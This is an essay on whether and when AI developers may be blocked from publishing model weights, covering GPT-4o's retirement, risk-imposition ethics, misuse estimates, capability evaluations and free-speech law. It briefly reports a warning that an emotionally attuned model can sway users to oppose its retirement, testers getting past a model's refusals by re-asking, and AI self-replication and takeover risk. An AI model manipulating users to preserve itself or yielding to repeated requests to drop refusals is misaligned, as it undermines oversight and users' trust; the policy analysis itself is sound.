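She can also change the model. She might retrain it on the published trials of her compound, or stop it from sending her to the doctor. Speakers of a language the developer neglected can train the model in that language. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) traced this freedom to the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who wanted developers everywhere to be able to study, modify and improve software. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it has a commercial interest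 in their spread. AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* reports that the letter also concedes that developers can't control weights once they are published.

For the pharmacist, this lack of control is much of the appeal. If she could make only the changes a reviewer had approved, she would have to ask permission again. The same freedom let the programmer produce Alder Warm.

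Releasing weights is irreversible, which makes a mistaken release worse but also lets anyone with a copy keep using the model after its maker or a government withdraws it. This protects people when the withdrawal is a mistake. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) cites the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 as proof that decisions made outside Europe can cut off Europeans' access. The programmer in Toronto who lost Fable 5 for 19 days could have kept working with a downloaded model.

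### The retirement of GPT-4o

Many people liked GPT-4o for its warmth, and some treated it as a friend or partner. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users after they protested. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a second removal, which took effect on February 13. Business customers could use GPT-4o in custom chatbots until April 3. Software developers could still use it through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs connect to the model. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that the API will drop GPT-4o in January 2027.

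OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered more of what people had liked about GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Harrison Dupré calculated that, with a reported 800 million weekly users, 0.1% would still be hundreds of thousands of people. The organisers of the *Save GPT-4o* petition objected that free users could not choose the model at all.

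Safety may have been another reason for retiring GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. The Tech Justice Law Project, which has brought lawsuits against OpenAI, said GPT-4o had encouraged young people to kill themselves and led adults to lose touch with reality.

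If OpenAI removed GPT-4o partly to protect adults who knew about these dangers and still wanted to keep it, the decision was partly paternalistic. Some users saw it that way. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts about the first removal, quotes one user who compared the loss of choice to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away".

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can influence people to oppose its retirement. If GPT-4o did this, the protests against its retirement are weaker evidence of what its users would want on reflection. But people also protest when they lose something good, and only about 27% of the 1,482 posts expressed emotional attachment. Others came from people who had built their work around the model. If a reviewer treats every objection as a symptom of dependence,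 users have no way to disagree.

Far more protesters asked for the service back than for the weights. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 27,560 contained at least one specific demand, and a post could contain more than one. About 46% of those 27,560 posts included a demand for OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them, 42% for access to GPT-4o, 20% for more control over changes to models, and only 3.5% for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently. These shares are approximate because an AI model sorted the posts and Wu had not finished checking the results.

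The petitions show a similar gap. By October 11, 2026, a petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures, while *Save GPT-4o*, a petition for its weights, had 472. These counts come from QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group had asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version or at least promise not to delete it. OpenAI had not responded.

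The coalition argued that publication would be safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings date from August 2024, so they apply to an earlier version than the one the coalition wanted. They also do not cover the suicides and delusions in the lawsuits.

If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, an informed adult could have kept using the model without OpenAI's permission. Her acceptance of the risk would cover only her own use, but a company could also have used the weights to build an app for teenagers, without OpenAI's age checks or its practice of moving sensitive conversations to another model.

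Even she might have been less independent than she hoped. Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, estimates that the model has 200 to 500 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Running Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion, required about $200,000 of hardware in early 2025. Many protesters would have had to rent computing power or rely on a hosting company, which could also change the model or stop offering it. But several companies could have hosted GPT-4o, and she could have switched if she was unhappy with one.

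### Does anyone have to publish?

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it withheld its own model, which users had never possessed. If an official orders a pharmacist to delete a model from her own computer for her own good, the official is taking away something she already has. An adult whose use endangers only herself therefore has a stronger claim against interference once she has a copy. Enforcing the order might also require searching her computer, which would be a further intrusion.

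This claim doesn't give people without a copy a right to one. The pharmacist's authority over her own life doesn't oblige a company to sell her a dosing schedule, much less to publish a model that millions of other people could use and alter.

Supporters of GPT-4o have a reasonable reply. One campaigner complained that OpenAI considers the model outdated enough to retire but too valuable ever to release. A reader whose favourite novel goes out of print still has her copy, whereas a ChatGPT user has no copy of the model once the service ends. If OpenAI no longer wants to run the model, it might seem to lose very little by publishing the weights.

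However, publishing the weights could reveal commercially valuable work, and OpenAI could not undo it if an app built on GPT-4o hurt a child. Less drastic measures could also meet many of the protesters' demands. OpenAI could have kept offering GPT-4o to verified adults, perhaps at a price that covered the cost. Because it knew that some people had come to depend on the model, it arguably owed them more than two weeks' notice. It could also preserve the weights without publishing them. QbitAI reports that Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. It also reports that Anthropic still lets paying users talk to Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026.

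Users will probably make similar demands again. In November 2026, some called the coming retirement of GPT-5.6 "painful" (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

The pharmacist's claim has more force when a company wants to publish. xAI has released the weights of older Grok models, and OpenAI chose to publish the weights of some of its other models. If a company offered to publish a retired companion model and officials forbade it solely because informed adults might grow too attached to it, that would be hard paternalism, and those adults could fairly object.

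The objection would be weaker if the officials were worried about children who might use the model through apps. Even then, they should first consider whether rules for app makers would protect the children well enough, because such rules would leave adults free to run the model themselves. If the model endangers strangers who never use it, rules for apps may not help, and neither the company's willingness to publish the model nor the users' consent settles whether the company should be allowed to.

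## How much risk to others justifies blocking a release of weights

If a developer publishes weights that help someone spread a deadly virus, a farmer in Malawi who has never used an AI model may die of it. The pharmacist's informed acceptance of her own risks does not justify the risk to the farmer. Mill's harm principle lets society restrict people to protect the farmer, but it does not settle how large the danger to her has to be, since nearly everything people do puts someone else at some risk.

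### Imposing risk without consent

A rule against exposing anyone to any risk without their consent would forbid driving, because a driver endangers every pedestrian he passes and cannot ask them all. It would also forbid cooking in a block of flats, where a fire could spread to the neighbours. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

Sune Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep a right against risk without forbidding ordinary life. One permits any risk below a threshold, and the other permits people to infringe the right if they compensate the people they put at risk. Holm finds serious practical problems with both. For the threshold, it is hard to explain why it should be one in a million rather than one in a hundred thousand, and someone could impose many risks that are each below it.

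The philosopher Endörfer sees a duty to compensate victims as an important part of any compromise between banning very useful activities and leaving victims to bear the loss. Compensation works fairly well for cars because drivers carry insurance. But no AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and the people it killed could not be compensated.

The simplest alternative is to add up the expected harms and benefits and allow the risk if the benefits are larger. This permits driving and the release of most AI models. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, objects that this method makes no moral distinction between endangering oneself and endangering somebody else for the same advantage. The method also gives no weight to the pharmacist's consent in itself.

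Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Cars endanger a pedestrian, for example, but she also benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and she may drive a car herself. The farmer could similarly benefit from open weights if someone retrained a model to give crop advice in Chichewa. If she gets nothing from them, she bears part of the risk while the developer and its users get the benefits.

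A third approach is to check whether a policy can be justified to each person separately. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) compares people's claims by what each could expect from the policy beforehand. Suppose a vaccine kills one child in a million but prevents a disease that kills one in a thousand. Every child is more likely to survive with the vaccine, so no parent has a good complaint in advance.

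*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that this method has consequences its supporters would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge policies by how people actually fare. Suppose a policy gives a million people a small convenience and kills one of them at random. If the convenience is worth a one-in-a-million risk of death, everyone gains in expectation, but the person who dies has a much stronger complaint than anyone would have about missing the convenience. Applied strictly, however, this reasoning would again forbid driving, because we know that cars will kill some people.

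The size of a single disaster may also matter apart from its expected harm. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm proposes that it is wrong to risk reparable harm on a larger scale than people could realistically repair. For example, a hospital can recover from a cyberattack, but a country might not recover if its hospitals, banks and power stations all failed in the same week.

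### A few malicious users among millions

Suppose Alder's developer wants to publish a successor that is much better at biology. Ten million informed users would gain 1 unit of wellbeing each. Twenty other people would use it to try to spread a deadly virus, and it would raise each one's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. A success would kill a million people, and each death counts as a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss is

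20 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 20,000,000

This is twice the total gain. In the earlier example of a million users, the company could turn a loss into a gain by screening out people who misunderstood the risk. Here the loss would remain even if all ten million users understood the risk perfectly, because the harm comes from one user in 500,000. A company hosting the model might catch some of these twenty users and close their accounts, but it could not do this if it had published the weights.

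There is also a 98% chance that none of the twenty succeeds (0.999^20 ≈ 0.98), in which case blocking the model would seem to have been unnecessary.

The 2025 forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. COVID killed about 30 million people, and the author thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so 100,000 would require a rise of about 0.33 points or some allowance for deadlier viruses. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many fairly competent bioterrorists there are. One commenter pointed out that terrorists have mostly ignored other cheap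 ways to do great damage.

Averaged over 8 billion people, 100,000 deaths a year gives the farmer a 1 in 80,000 annual risk of death. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, so the models would add a risk about a twelfth as large as the average person's risk from traffic. The farmer uses the roads but not the models, so this comparison may make the added risk sound more acceptable than it is.

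The author puts the annual cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion and doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing are that large, but still thinks publication would probably do more good than harm. Open weights help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both effects could reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which the author puts at roughly 30%. But the author would not campaign for publication, which would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit.

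A year of open weights would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by only 1 in 80,000. But nobody can measure effects that small, and an equal increase in that chance would double the losses. The author accepts that open weights might also speed up AI progress, which could increase the risk. Another commenter found little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models, as they mostly worked with smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models, withhold the biggest, and keep most of the benefit.

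The author expects publication to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can copy and sustain themselves without human help. Open models have moved closer to the first threshold since 2025. Willison (2026) mentions in *Open letters about AI development* that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a small AI model, though this does not show how much it could speed up research.

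### Marginal and cumulative risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) assesses it by comparing open models with closed ones, with other technologies such as search engines, and with the open models that people can already download. If a model provides only the information about poisons that a library book does, blocking its release does not reduce the risk of poisoning.

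The third comparison has a weakness, because every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose twenty releases each add a 0.5% chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. A reviewer who would never approve a single release with a 9.5% chance of disaster might approve all twenty of these. To keep the total below 1%, the reviewer could allow each release to add only about 0.05%.

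This calculation assumes that each release adds a separate danger. If the second model only helps the same attackers do what they could already do with the first, it adds very little danger, and its developer is right to say so. The danger builds up when each model lets attackers do a little more than the last. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. A review body could also compare each model with both the newest models and a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026.

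NTIA itself warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another that is equally unsafe.

### Three attempts to apply these tests

After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was not enough to show either that the government should restrict open weights or that it should never restrict them. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. The actions it considered included bans on publishing weights, export controls, licences and compulsory staged release.

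NTIA also warned that evidence good enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model was out, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. The agency therefore suggested watching closed models for early warnings, since open models tend to reach similar abilities months or years later.

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to get evidence of its risks by retraining it, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human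 experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some biological capability to what open models already offered, and published the model anyway. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) attributes the approval partly to gpt-oss being behind the best closed models.

Retraining the model was the right kind of test because it estimated what an attacker could get from the weights, rather than what the model would do as released. The comparison with a closed model is less reassuring, since a model that is nearly as capable but lacks a provider's filters may be much more useful to an attacker. The comparison with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI is better evidence that publishing gpt-oss added little risk, but it relies on the moving baseline.

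The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 uses four factors: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could get out of it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because the developer loses its controls once the weights are published, an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Under the framework, developers may publish "green" models in full but should restrict or stage the release of "yellow" ones, for example by letting vetted researchers use them first. They should suspend the release of "red" models.

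Z.AI, which helped write the framework, did something like this with its GLM-5.3 model. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework also describes a way to make some models safe enough to publish, which is to keep hazardous material out of their training data. These models resist harmful retraining much better than models that developers patch afterwards, although an attacker can still supply the missing information while using the model.

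The framework relies on an overall judgment and sets no numerical limit on the risk to outsiders. A developer that wants to publish could therefore rate a yellow model green, and Z.AI would be judging its own products.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects how long defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier.

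These estimates do not show how soon open models will catch up with the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind the frontier.

Open models can also be cheaper to misuse. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. It occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

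### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and said it would publish the weights by July 27. Before it did, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the model's hacking ability. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, whereas the best models did so about 20 times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. TechInformed reported that Moonshot then published the weights.

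Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington because it nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft and many other companies published their letter in defence of open weights. Google and OpenAI signed soon afterwards, and Willison counted 235 signatories by August 2.

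The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposes prohibiting them. It argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that many independent researchers will find flaws one company would miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement Anthropic published on July 27 that the company had never supported a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He repeated his call for mandatory safety tests of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

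He disagreed with the letter most clearly about biology. An attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine could take years. Giving both sides the same model would then help the attacker more. The letter's argument fits software better, since a defender can use a model to find and repair a flaw. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that even there, defenders need a better model than attackers have, which was also the idea behind Project Glasswing.

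Amodei thought open models were at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, but he did not claim to know, and he wanted to settle the question by testing. Tests can measure how much a model helps someone make a virus, but they are less informative about how many people would try or how fast a health service would respond.

Dries Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, took a position between a ban and unconditional openness. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and describes himself as firmly in favour of open weights. He would let a government block publication only if it had clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions was yes:

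1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people can already use?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, rather than move access to another country or another channel?

By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something comparable, so fraud and ordinary abuse would not count. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached this point, but he thought one eventually would. For lesser dangers, he would give each party duties that match what it controls, just as the law regulates car makers, drivers and bars separately.

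The test is clear and would prevent a government from blocking a model merely because it was foreign or embarrassing. But his first question compares the model with existing tools, so twenty small increases in risk could all pass. Clear evidence may also be unavailable until after publication, when blocking the release would achieve nothing.

### Who has to prove what

An August 2025 article in AI Frontiers argued against precaution. It said that powerful open models should be legal by default and that governments should restrict them only for an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce. A model's safeguards are not the only protection, since a bank can block a suspicious payment and a DNA manufacturer can refuse to supply a dangerous sequence. If the best models were all closed, everyone except their developers would have to rent them, which the article calls "digital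 feudalism". Its author would still accept outside testing before release and a written explanation of the developer's decision.

The article also argued that the best models gave wrongdoers only negligible advantages, which is now out of date for hacking. Its more durable point is that a risk estimate deserves less weight when nobody has much confidence in it. Otherwise a reviewer could justify blocking almost any release by imagining a terrible disaster and giving it a small probability.

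The opposite mistake is to demand proof that a disaster will probably happen. Let q be the chance of a disaster that a block would prevent, H the harm it would do and B the benefits that people would lose because of the block. On a simple weighing of costs and benefits, the reviewer should block the release when

qH > B

and therefore when q > B/H. If the disaster would be a thousand times as bad as losing the benefits, a 0.1% chance is enough. The reviewer does not have to show that a disaster is likely, but does need good reason to think that the chance is 0.1% rather than 0.001%.

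Who should have to provide that evidence depends on which view one takes:

| View | Burden of proof |
|---|---|
| Weighing harms and benefits | Neither side has a special burden, and the better expected result wins |
| Fair exchange of risks | The developer must show that the people it endangers also benefit |
| Justifiability to each person | The developer must be able to answer the person with the strongest complaint |
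| Openness by default | The government must show an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures would not reduce |
| The two-part test | The government must have clear evidence on both questions |
| Compulsory testing | The developer must submit to tests, and the results decide |

Tests may not settle whether a model is safe enough to release. Zhang quotes the researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." The same month, Anthropic warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out the next level of dangerous capability in its own models. Developers might therefore never be able to publish a capable model if they had to prove it safe, but requiring governments to prove danger instead might lead them to approve a model that nobody had managed to test properly.

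It seems fair to divide the burden of proof between the developer and the government. The developer has the model, knows how it was made and wants to expose other people to it, so it should pay for serious attempts to make the model dangerous and let outsiders check the results. The government would then have to explain why those results justify a block. When tests are inconclusive, the decision could depend on the worst plausible harm. A release that might make fraud slightly easier should go ahead, while one that might help an amateur start a pandemic should wait for better tests.

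### If others publish anyway

A block protects the farmer only if attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. If the United States blocked an American model no better than Kimi K3, an attacker could download Kimi K3 instead. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) expects an American withdrawal from open-weight models to make the world less safe, because other countries would rely on Chinese models that may be more dangerous.

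A block can still be useful if the model is ahead of every other open one. Suppose publishing it would add a 0.5% chance of disaster a year, and a rival would publish an equal model five months later. The block would avoid about 0.2 percentage points of risk (0.5 × 5/12). It would do more good if defenders used those months to repair software or stock up on vaccines. The delay depends on the model's lead over other open models, so the gap of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured between open and closed models is not an estimate of it.

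Other measures might reach developers that a domestic block cannot. Amodei wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would make it harder to train the most powerful models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Hedlin would rather have the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies that deliver open models that meet set performance and safety standards. He also thinks China would take American proposals for joint safety rules more seriously if the rules restricted American open models too.

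The claim that others will publish anyway is also a prediction that needs evidence. Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing, even though it competes with other Chinese companies that publish weights. If every developer relies on this excuse, they will all publish models that none of them would have published without it.

The excuse is weaker for a developer than for a government. On Hansson's view, a company that exposes the farmer to a risk has to justify doing so, and the fact that another company would have exposed her to the same risk doesn't justify it. But a government that forbids publication takes away real benefits to protect people, so it should be able to show that the ban would protect someone.

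### Free speech and licences to publish weights

In the United States, requiring developers to get a licence before publishing weights might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law could restrict weights because of what they enable people to do, and that courts have upheld such laws even for source code.

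Another essay in Lawfare takes the other side, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Preventing a pandemic is a compelling interest, but banning every model above a certain size might not be narrow enough.

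Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still classify limits on open release as a prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication). American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme, whether or not weights count as speech.

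The Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is a useful guide to what those protections might be. Maryland required cinemas to get a board's approval before showing a film. The Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and must either grant a licence or go to court within a short fixed time. A judge must then make the final decision promptly. Other cases require definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

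A licensing law for weights could adopt all of these rules. It might give an agency 30 days to approve a model or ask a court to block it, under published criteria for what counts as too dangerous. The White House's August 2026 framework would fall short because officials had still not published it by October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

These rules would put the burden of proof on the government, which fits Buytaert's test better than a duty on developers to prove safety. But to show that a model can help someone make a virus, the agency might have to describe how, and doing so in a public hearing would spread the information it wanted to contain. A judge could hear that part of the evidence in private, with the developer's lawyers present, and publish the decision without those details.

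The government's reason for the block would matter too. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down a Virginia law that stopped pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. The state feared that customers would choose cheap pharmacists over good ones, and the Court rejected this as a "highly paternalistic approach". If weights are speech, an official who wanted to keep a model from informed adults for their own good would face the same objection. An official trying to protect the farmer from a virus would avoid that objection but would still have to prove the danger.
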